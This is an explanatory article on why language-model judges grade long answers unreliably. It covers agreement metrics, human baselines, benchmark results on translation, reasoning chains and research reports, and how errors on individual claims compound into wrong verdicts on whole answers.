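# Why language models judge long answers unreliably: self-evaluation, judge bias and scoring without human labels

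## How a language model grades text, and how the grader is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It can also grade text if a developer gives it a prompt containing a question, an answer and grading instructions, and it then returns a score or a verdict. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM-as-a-judge or an autorater. *Model judge* is a plainer name for any language model prompted or trained to score, compare or check text. Companies and academics use model judges because an essay or a piece of advice has no single right wording that an ordinary program could match, and because human graders are slow and expensive.

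Most of the evidence that model judges grade well comes from answers of a few hundred words or fewer, but current models write reports of many thousands of words. A long answer makes many claims and may have to meet many requirements at once. How well a judge's performance on short answers predicts its performance on long ones depends on how the judge grades and what the tests of judges measured.

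### What goes into a judge and what comes out

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function with two inputs, an instruction and the content to grade. The instruction contains the original task, the form the verdict should take, and any extra guidance. This guidance may include a reference answer (a solution known to be good) or a rubric, which is a list of requirements, called criteria, that the judge checks the answer against. The content is one or more answers. The judge outputs a verdict that a program can extract, often with a written explanation.

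Judging takes three basic forms. In pointwise judging the model scores one answer alone, in pairwise judging it chooses between two, and in listwise judging it ranks several. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much the form matters. Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $100 + $90 + $90 = $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and another $295.

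Zheng and colleagues showed both answers to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and asked which was better. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer accurate. When asked the question without the two answers, it gave the correct total, $280. So a model that can solve a problem may still fail to grade it, because the answer under review influences its reasoning. In a test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had produced separately reduced them to 3.

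For pointwise judging, the prompt would contain only the $295 answer and a request to rate it from 1 to 10. A judge that added correctly would presumably rate the answer near the bottom of the scale, while one that repeated GPT-4's mistake would rate it near the top. With a rubric, the judge might check whether the answer states a single total, whether that total is $280, and whether the answer shows its working. The $295 answer meets only the first criterion. The rubric requires three decisions instead of one, but it identifies the fault, which a bare rating does not. The pairwise verdict does not show that both answers are wrong.

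Comparing every pair of systems takes 15 comparisons per question for 6 systems and 190 for 20. Pointwise scoring avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss subtle differences and that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes.

A judge's score can be calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible scores, instead of read from the text it writes. Before a model emits a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 to compute a weighted average. If the model puts 10% on "3", 60% on "4" and 30% on "5", the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. This gives a finer score than a whole number and removes the randomness of sampling. A reward model produces no written verdict. It is a network that developers train to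 output a number for each answer, usually so that they can train another model to produce answers that score highly. To compare reward models with prompted judges, *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, has the reward model score two answers separately and counts the higher-scoring answer as its preference.

A judge can grade another model's answers or its own. Grading its own is called self-evaluation. Many studies mix the two without drawing attention to it. For example, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from six models, including GPT-4 itself.

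### Measuring a judge's errors

Testing a judge requires answers that already have a verdict the tester treats as correct, called the reference label. Suppose 100 answers have such labels and 20 of them contain a fault. A judge flags 15 of the 20 faulty answers and 10 of the 80 faultless ones.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 15 + 70 out of 100, or 85%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real faults that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of faultless items that it flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 87.5%. Accuracy alone can make a useless judge look good. A judge that never flagged anything would have 80% accuracy on this set and a sensitivity of zero.

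Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged answers at random at its own usual rate. The judge flags 25% of the answers and the labels mark 20% as faulty, so pₑ is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59 on labels where one rating dominated. One weakness of kappa is that pₑ already accounts for the average difference in strictness between the two raters, which, as *Judging the Judges* (2024) points out, is part of what a tester wants to measure.

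When a judge scores answers on a scale, testers often report AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. If three correct answers score 9, 8 and 5 and two incorrect ones score 6 and 3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge can have a high AUROC even if it scores every answer far too high.

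Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches its share of correct verdicts. To compute the calibration error, a tester groups the verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Say a judge is 90% confident in 60 verdicts and right on 45 of them (75%), and 60% confident in 40 others and right on 26 (65%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the weighted error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Calibration figures are too scarce. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges but left calibration out because most providers do not reveal token probabilities.

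A judge's errors also distort the pass rate that users see. Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, *s* the judge's sensitivity to faults and *f* its false-alarm rate. The judge then passes a share θ(1 − *f*) + (1 − θ)(1 − *s*) of the answers, a formula that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives in other notation. (Papers in this line of work tend to use "sensitivity" for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.) *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. By the formula, this judge would pass 30% of the answers from a system that is never right and 90% from one that is always right. Anyone who has measured both error rates on labelled answers can solve the formula for θ.

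The repair fails if the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared and the tester assumes they are the same. In a worked example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version of a system raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and it wrongly accepts 5% of the bad answers from either. The measured share of good answers therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point, even though the true share rose.

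### Where reference labels come from

Some labels come from a program or a known answer, as with the bookstore total. Most long-form writing has neither, so researchers ask people to grade it. For one set of research reports, Chen and colleagues had two annotators with relevant backgrounds score each document from 0 to 10 on logical structure, presentation and bias, and brought in a third when the two were far apart. They also use a set in which three experts scored each report, and the original study measured 68% agreement among them. When experts differ that much, a judge cannot match all of them, and its score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would have done.

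The best-known result in the field comes from such a comparison. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen human on 85% of first-turn votes, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. They concluded that strong model judges match human preferences about as well as humans match one another.

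The 85% figure is somewhat inflated. Norman and colleagues retested MT-Bench with judges released up to April 2026 and found that raw agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their 85% also excludes ties, which seems to explain much of the gap. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues measured 66% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if the chance rate is 33%. Much of the judges' trouble on MT-Bench is therefore with close calls.

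GPT-4 agreed with people more often (85%) than people agreed with each other (81%), but that doesn't make it a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues explain this in an appendix and add a fairer comparison. Individual humans agreed with the majority of human votes 90% of the time, which is the most any judge could have reached.

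*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to three software-engineering benchmarks. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and graded scales. In one benchmark, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The students' agreement with one another was 0.23, and the model Mistral Large's agreement with their median rating was 0.28. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a median is a steadier target than one person's ratings. Scoring each student against the median of the other eight raised the human figure to 0.40. That removes the model's apparent lead, though the sample is too small to prove the students better. Across all three benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies fell below this matched human baseline overall, and replacing them with Claude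 Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 brought no consistent gain.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans supply the labels, so an agreement figure is incomplete without saying who they were. Narayanan took 1,600 news summaries that two panels had rated, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, and scored them all with a single judge. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker predicted the rest of the crowd panel well (about 0.62), so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, because the two panels were measuring different things.

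### The spread of model judges, and the short answers behind it

These cautions did not slow adoption. In June 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added a GPT-4-graded MT-Bench score to a public ranking that had until then relied largely on users' votes. In Arena-Hard, a later benchmark described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Judges then came to be used in training models as well as evaluating them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, list reward modelling among the established uses, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, note growing interest in rubric-based judging for training models on tasks where correctness is hard to verify.

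Safety testing came later, and the MT-Bench paper acknowledges that it largely neglected safety. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a judge to detect undesirable behaviour in chatbots. It reports the judge's agreement with human annotators (a kappa of 0.71) alongside the annotators' agreement with one another (0.76), which is needed to interpret the first figure. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges graded replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, and their kappas against a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75.

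Confidence in all these uses depends on a few benchmarks for judges, and the answers in them are short. Chen and colleagues counted the tokens in seven: MT-Bench, JudgeBench, LLMBar, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, PreferenceBench and RPR. JudgeBench's labels record objective correctness, and LLMBar tests judges on answers that look good but ignore the instructions. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 consist of preferred and rejected answers. PreferenceBench supplies explicit criteria, and RPR tests whether a judge adapts when the context changes what a good answer is. The last row of the table gives Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, for comparison.

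| Benchmark | Mean answer length (tokens) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| RPR | 94 | 89 |
| LLMBar | 106 | 49 |
| PreferenceBench | 177 | 168 |
| MT-Bench | 194 | 142 |
| RewardBench | 195 | 115 |
| RewardBench 2 | 312 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | 446 | 387 |
| LongJudgeBench | 9,250 | not given |

The answers behind the 85% figure averaged 194 tokens, about one long paragraph. Those in LongJudgeBench, where judges reach only moderate accuracy, are nearly fifty times as long. Another recent benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, has answers of around 3,000 tokens, but a model judge produced most of its labels, so a judge that scores well on it may share the labelling model's errors. A grader of a research report also has to check whether its sections are consistent and whether it covers each subtopic in enough depth, and one-paragraph answers hardly test either skill.

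## What happens to judging accuracy as documents get longer

Judges could do worse on long answers simply because long answers come from different tasks than short ones. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) removed that possibility by having judges grade the same text several times, in pieces of different sizes. The text came from machine translations in a 2024 research competition (English into German and Spanish, Japanese into Chinese), and human annotators had already marked the translation errors. The smallest pieces were segments of one or a few sentences, averaging 103 tokens including the source text. The middle size was a whole document, at 507 tokens, and the largest was five randomly chosen documents joined together, at 2,713 tokens.

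The joined documents are unrelated, and the reference labels for a long piece are the labels of its segments combined. A judge unaffected by length would therefore report the same errors at all three sizes. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each listed the faulty stretches of text, called error spans, and rated each error as minor, major or critical. A program then added up penalty points to score the translation.

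The judges reported fewer errors in the same text when they received it in longer pieces. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o as judges, fewer pairs of translation systems also came out in the same order as in the human annotations. Overlooking errors could make the ranking worse in this way. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in a document and another makes 20. A judge that finds most of them will separate the two systems clearly, but one that stops after listing about eight will give both nearly the same score.

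Judging could get worse as documents grow for three reasons. The judge may overlook passages in a long input or fail to use them. It may read well enough but report only some of what it finds. Or long documents may require harder judgments, such as whether a report answers its question. Harder judgments probably don't explain the result of the translation experiment, because the sentences and their labels stay the same as the input grows. Telling the first two causes apart takes further tests.

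### Judges that stop listing errors too early

Domhan and Zhu found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged a whole English–German document, its list of errors averaged about 300 tokens. When it judged each segment of the same documents separately, the combined lists averaged about 1,000 tokens per document. They suggest that the model stops before listing every error because chat models rarely write replies that long. In a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens.

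The gap between 300 and 1,000 tokens doesn't prove this alone. A judge that grades ten segments separately also has ten chances to flag something harmless, so some of the additional errors could be false alarms. Domhan and Zhu's focus sentence prompting is a better test. The judge gets the full source text and translation but has to list the errors in only one sentence. A program repeats the prompt for every sentence and collects the answers, so no reply has to be long.

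With this method, the number of reported errors varied much less across the three sizes, especially for GPT-4o, and the ranking of systems held up on long pieces. In long documents, the reported spans also overlapped better with those that people had marked, so the additional errors were not mainly false alarms. The judge still had the whole text in its prompt each time, which suggests that the main problem is reporting errors, although naming a sentence may also help the judge read by showing it where to look.

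Judging each sentence in a separate prompt means repeating the whole text every time. A text of 2,700 tokens with 50 sentences needs 50 prompts and about 135,000 tokens of input instead of 2,700. Caching avoids much of the repeated processing by letting a provider reuse its work on the part that the prompts share.

Fine-tuning also worked. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 human-annotated examples of all three sizes. The resulting model reported a stable number of errors and ranked systems well at every size, even for language pairs that were not in its training data. On the two smaller sizes, it reported fewer errors than the other methods but ranked systems no worse. For comparing systems, then, finding a similar share of errors at every length seems to matter more than finding every error.

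Other remedies did little to stop the judges' rankings from getting worse with length. When the prompt contained five worked examples about as long as the text to be judged, the judges reported only slightly more errors and their rankings still declined. Asking for an overall quality score after the list of errors didn't help either. Asking the judge to explain each error improved the rankings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku at every length, but the decline remained.

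Sentence-by-sentence checking misses source sentences that the translation omits, because it only goes through the sentences of the translation. For example, a translated lease that lacks the sentence letting the tenant cancel within 14 days will pass if every remaining sentence is correct. For this reason, Domhan and Zhu recommend the fine-tuned judge where one is available. They did not test whether judges notice faults that involve several sentences, such as a term translated in two different ways.

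A similar pattern appears in DeltaBench, a benchmark of errors in the long chains of reasoning that some models write before they answer. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 such chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections. Human annotators marked the sections that contain errors, and a judge given the whole chain has to list them all.

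The usual score for this kind of task is F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty. F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), so it is high only if both are high. The best judge on DeltaBench, GPT-4 Turbo, had an average sensitivity of 57%, precision of 37% and F1 of 41%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, and OpenAI's o1-preview had an F1 of 27%. Judges were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors.

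F1 fell markedly between chains of 1,000–3,000 tokens and chains of 4,000–7,000. It stayed steadier for process reward models, which are networks trained to score each step of a solution. These models go through a chain section by section, much as focus sentence prompting goes through a translation. However, their F1 was lower, at only 29% for the best of them. They were more useful for deciding where to look first. In about half of the chains, the section that the best process reward model scored lowest contained an error.

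DeltaBench is weaker evidence about length than the translation experiment, because its long and short chains are different texts. Models tend to write more when a problem is hard, and errors in hard problems are harder to spot. The results also show false alarms as well as missed errors. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 37%, so most of the sections it flagged were sound.

### Does a long input weaken reading?

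The most direct evidence that length alone can hurt performance comes from tests on ordinary problems rather than on judging. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could solve and put thousands of irrelevant tokens between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check whether the models could still find the information they needed.

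In one problem from Du and colleagues, x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46, and the task is to find x₃. The model they tested answered 146. When they inserted 25,000 spaces before the question, it repeated all three equations correctly and stated that x₂ equals 100, but then concluded that x₃ could not be determined because the value of x₂ was missing. Du and colleagues also extended 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of them exactly, but its accuracy on the extended problems fell by 24%.

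Du and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that it processed only the facts and the question, with a large gap between their positions. Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens, so the filler's content does not fully explain the loss. One possible reason is that the model saw few such distances in training. Having the model first copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt recovered much of the loss. For Mistral 7B, another small open model, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 67% at about 26,000 tokens.

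Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o dropped 7 percentage points on the mathematics problems, 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and nothing on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 improved on the mathematics problems.

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a judge compares answers to a question about a long text. The text grows while the answers stay short. They tested four open models as judges, two with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. With texts under 1,000 tokens, the best judge was right nearly every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, and at 128,000 tokens Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on one of the two tasks.

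Guessing between two answers would give a score of about 50%, so poor reading alone can't explain a score of zero. Tang and colleagues found that judges often ignored the required output format when the input was long, or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. The benchmark's labels are also imperfect, because they are based on automatic measures such as word overlap with a known good answer. Further training on long inputs raised the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B's average score on the full benchmark from 31% to 44%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41%.

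The problem seems largely solved for stronger models on this benchmark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed at about 81% from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small model built to make quick decisions without written reasoning, was statistically indistinguishable from the large models at 4,000 tokens (78%) but lost about 20 points by 8,000. Kev-4B's results for the longest group of documents are rough because they are based on only nine items.

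So weaker reading of long documents causes errors in small and older judges, but it is much less certain that it does so in the strongest current models. The steady result for GPT-5.6 is limited because a judge comparing two short answers about a long text only has to find the few passages that matter, while a judge grading a long report has to check every passage.

### Judgments that are hard at any length

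Two benchmarks show that judges often do poorly even on short answers and single sentences, so reading and reporting cannot explain all of their errors.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,323 comparisons between paragraph-length answers to questions in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The researchers chose pairs of similar quality, for example two student answers with close marks, and gave the judge an expert-checked reference answer. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie. In the main test, the best model, o1-mini, was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 79.9% for people with doctorates. GPT-5 later reached 62.5%.

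Judges hardly ever declared a tie. When human annotators had called two answers equal, the best judge agreed in 9% of the English cases and 15% of the Chinese ones. Fan and colleagues classified the mistakes of two judge models and found that most were failures to identify an answer's key points or to penalise irrelevant and incorrect material. These failures already occur with paragraph-length answers and would matter more in a report of many pages.

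*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For example, a story set in Bangladesh may have a character visit a coffee shop where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. The benchmark has 1,050 responses, which average 32 sentences and about seven errors each. Native speakers and two models searched for errors, and an error counted only if all the human annotators who checked it agreed.

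The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors with a precision of 46%, for an F1 of 0.51. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. Models had helped find the errors, which may inflate the scores of judges from the same families. Of the errors that people had found, no judge caught more than 48%. The precision figures may be somewhat too low, because the annotators did not try to find every error, and a real error they missed counts as a false alarm when a judge flags it.

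*JuICE* also includes a test much like focus sentence prompting, in which the judge receives the whole response but only has to check one given sentence for errors. This should have raised the judges' sensitivity sharply if their main problem were that they stop listing errors too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a somewhat higher F1 of 0.57, but Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 24% of the faulty sentences.

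Judges were best at catching obvious language mistakes and wrong facts, and worst at noticing when a response left out something local readers would consider essential. In the sentence test, the best judges found between 10% and 31% of these omissions. Better instructions can't supply cultural knowledge that a model lacks, but they helped a little. When the prompt to the open model Gemma 4 31B defined the types of error and gave examples, its sensitivity rose from 34% to 39%, though its precision fell from 60% to 52%.

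### LongJudgeBench: outputs of 9,250 tokens

LongJudgeBench, the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, combines six datasets of long outputs, all labeled by human annotators. Two consist of research reports. In SurGE, two researchers with doctoral training in computer science ranked four scientific surveys on each of 41 topics, once for structure and once for content. In WritingPreferenceBench, 11 professional evaluators scored creative writing. VerifyBench contains long worked solutions, labeled by whether the final answer matches the known one. In MA, a set of medical reviews, eight graduate students compared reviews for depth of insight.

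Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of eight judges. Each judge graded the outputs without aids, with a rubric, with reference material such as a known answer or an expert-written report, and with both a rubric and reference material. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same output as the annotators or, on VerifyBench, the share of correct verdicts. Accuracy averaged 0.56 across the 32 combinations of judge and aids, and only 12 exceeded 0.60. Qwen3-Max with reference material scored highest, at 0.67. The table gives averages over the eight judges, calculated from the paper's published results.

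| Dataset | Mean length (tokens) | No aids | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurGE, structure | 28,758 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| SurGE, content | 28,758 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| DeepResearch Bench (research reports) | 18,013 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| RealDeepResearch (research reports) | 10,131 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| MA (medical reviews) | 4,764 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 3,509 | 0.58 | 0.58 | none |
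| VerifyBench | 3,053 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Chen and colleagues compare the average accuracy of 0.56 to tossing a coin, which is a little unfair to the judges. If a judge gives two reports the same score and the annotators' averages differ even slightly, the judge gets that pair wrong. Refusals and inputs too long for the judge's context window also count as wrong. On RealDeepResearch, average accuracy without aids was 0.42, which is worse than a coin toss, but every judge's ranking of the reports had a positive correlation with the human ranking (between 0.18 and 0.35, where random scores would give about zero), so the judges did pick up some of the differences in quality, though not many.

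A stronger or newer model was not always a better judge. Without aids, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.46, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 0.55 with its reasoning step off. Turning that step on lowered Qwen3-32B's average across all settings from 0.58 to 0.53, although it helped on RealDeepResearch.

Reference material raised average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59, but about three quarters of the gain on the datasets that have references comes from VerifyBench. VerifyBench defines its labels by agreement with the known answer, so a judge that has the answer only needs to compare, while a judge without it has to solve the problem. On the other datasets, a reference sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. For a research report or a medical review, an expert's version is one of many good ones, and a judge still has to decide which differences from it matter.

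Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where they raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71. With rubrics, all eight judges scored between 0.69 and 0.72. There may be little room left for improvement, since the experts who labelled those reports agreed with one another only 68% of the time, though the two percentages may not measure agreement in the same way. On survey content and medical insight, rubrics made the judges worse. Judges given both a rubric and a reference averaged 0.58, slightly lower than with a reference alone. The combined prompt is very long, and some judges ran out of space.

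Length does not explain the differences in accuracy between datasets. Without aids, the judges' average accuracy was 0.55 on solutions of about 3,000 tokens, on reports of 18,000 tokens, and on the structure of surveys of almost 29,000 tokens. The two sets of research reports have almost the same median length, about 9,600 tokens, but accuracy was 0.55 on one and 0.42 on the other.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether length affected accuracy within each dataset. They sorted the items by length into four equal groups and measured the accuracy of four strong judges in each group. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it was highest in the second-shortest group. It had no consistent trend on the medical reviews, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts. These results don't support a general rule that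 longer documents are harder to judge.

Even the three declines may not be due to length. In VerifyBench, as in DeltaBench, harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so difficulty could explain the decline. In SurGE, each topic has four surveys, one by a human author and three by automatic systems. One of those systems writes about 2,200 tokens, while the other two write over 40,000. Chen and colleagues measured a pair's length as the average length of its two texts, so the shortest pairs mostly include the brief survey, and the longest mostly compare surveys from the two systems that write over 40,000 tokens. Those two systems may be closer in quality, which would make the choice harder at any length.

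One of the failures they describe illustrates a harder judgment. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecules might be oriented in any direction. The effect of a field depends on its angle to the molecule, so if the orientation is unknown, a simulation with one arbitrary direction may be a poor guide to the real system. A useful answer has to address that, for example by explaining how to simulate several directions and combine the results.

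The report ran to about 12,000 tokens. It covered Gaussian's commands for electric fields at length, along with a second program, VASP, and other general topics, but included only a few sentences on the unknown orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, and the 14,000-token report mainly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

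Chen and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common such failures are. Part of each gap may also come from general leniency, if Qwen3-Max gives most reports high scores. Length probably contributed, because 12,000 tokens of competent material on related topics can look like a thorough answer. Measuring how much it contributed would require a comparison with a short report that neglects the same question.

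The remedy that worked for translations would not have helped with the chemistry report. The report's sentences about Gaussian and VASP may all be correct, so a judge that checked them one at a time could pass every one. To detect the fault, the judge has to identify what the user most needed to know and then assess how much of the report covers it.

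## How errors on single claims add up to a wrong verdict on the whole

Judging a long answer in small pieces keeps a judge from stopping too early, as the translation experiment showed, but it also replaces one verdict with many, each of which can be wrong. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. If an answer passes only when every claim in it passes, wrongly rejecting a single claim is enough to fail an answer that has no errors. A longer answer gives the judge more chances to make this mistake.

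### All-or-nothing verdicts

Let *f* be the probability that the judge marks a true claim as false. It then accepts a true claim with probability 1 − *f*. If its mistakes on different claims are independent, it accepts all *n* claims of a faultless answer with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 0.05, the probability that the judge passes all 20 claims in a faultless answer is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so it flags 64% of such answers. With 60 claims it flags 95%, even though its accuracy on each claim is the same.

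A judge more lenient than the strict one in the table (*f* = 0.05) raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. If a judge flags a false claim with probability *s* and a true one with probability *f*, an answer with *n* claims, *k* of them false, passes with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A lenient judge with *f* = 0.005 and *s* = 0.5 flags only 10% of faultless 20-claim answers, but it passes 45% of those with one error.

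| Claims in the answer | Strict judge: faultless answers flagged | Lenient judge: faultless answers flagged | Lenient judge: answers with one error passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% | 49% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 45% |
| 60 | 95% | 26% | 37% |
| 200 | over 99% | 63% | 18% |

The lenient judge still misses half of the errors in long answers. In the last column it looks better at catching them because more of the faulty answers fail when it wrongly flags one of their true claims.

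To fail no more than 5% of faultless 60-claim answers, a judge would need a false-alarm rate below 0.09%, or less than one false alarm per 1,100 true claims. Even if an answer failed only when at least two of its claims were flagged, the strict judge would still fail 26% of faultless answers with 20 claims and 81% of those with 60.

Real errors accumulate in the same way. If 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 40% of 50-claim answers contain at least one false claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of systems that look up legal texts before answering, therefore reports both the share of claims that are hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one such claim.

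In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI agents on 230 financial requests. They counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing in the agent's record of its work supported it and outside evidence refuted it. Depending on the agent, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim. If a single hallucinated claim fails a response, even a perfect judge would fail nearly half of the worst agent's responses.

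When false claims are rare, many of a judge's flags are false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 flags 18 of the false claims and 49 of the 980 true ones, so only 27% of its flags are right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found a similar problem in practice. An automatic verifier flagged between 141 and 157 claims in each of four versions of a medical system, and an audit confirmed only 45% to 51% of them as hallucinations. The rest were verifier mistakes or differences between sources or guideline versions.

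Checking flagged claims a second time reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If two independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a claim fails only when both flag it, the combined rate is 0.25%. The share of faultless 20-claim answers that fail then drops from 64% to 5%. However, if each check catches 80% of errors, the two together catch only 64%. Zhou and colleagues used a rule of this kind, checking claims that lacked support in the agent's record against outside evidence. That evidence confirmed between 43% and 91% of these claims, which would otherwise have been wrongly counted as hallucinations.

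### When mistakes come together

In practice, a judge's mistakes are rarely independent. A judge that misinterprets the question may flag every claim in an answer, and a judge that has little knowledge of a topic will make more mistakes on all answers about it.

When false alarms cluster in this way, the all-or-nothing rule fails fewer faultless answers. In the extreme case, the judge flags every claim in 5% of faultless answers and none in the others. Its false-alarm rate per claim is still 5%, but it fails only 5% of faultless answers, however long they are. In a milder case, *f* is 0.01 for half of the answers and 0.09 for the other half. The average is still 0.05, but the judge fails 52% of faultless 20-claim answers instead of 64%.

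A judge is more likely to miss every error in an answer when the errors come from the same misconception. Suppose an answer has three false claims and the judge has a 50% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, it misses all three 12.5% of the time. If all three claims repeat one misconception, which the judge either recognises or doesn't, it misses all three 50% of the time.

### Averages over claims

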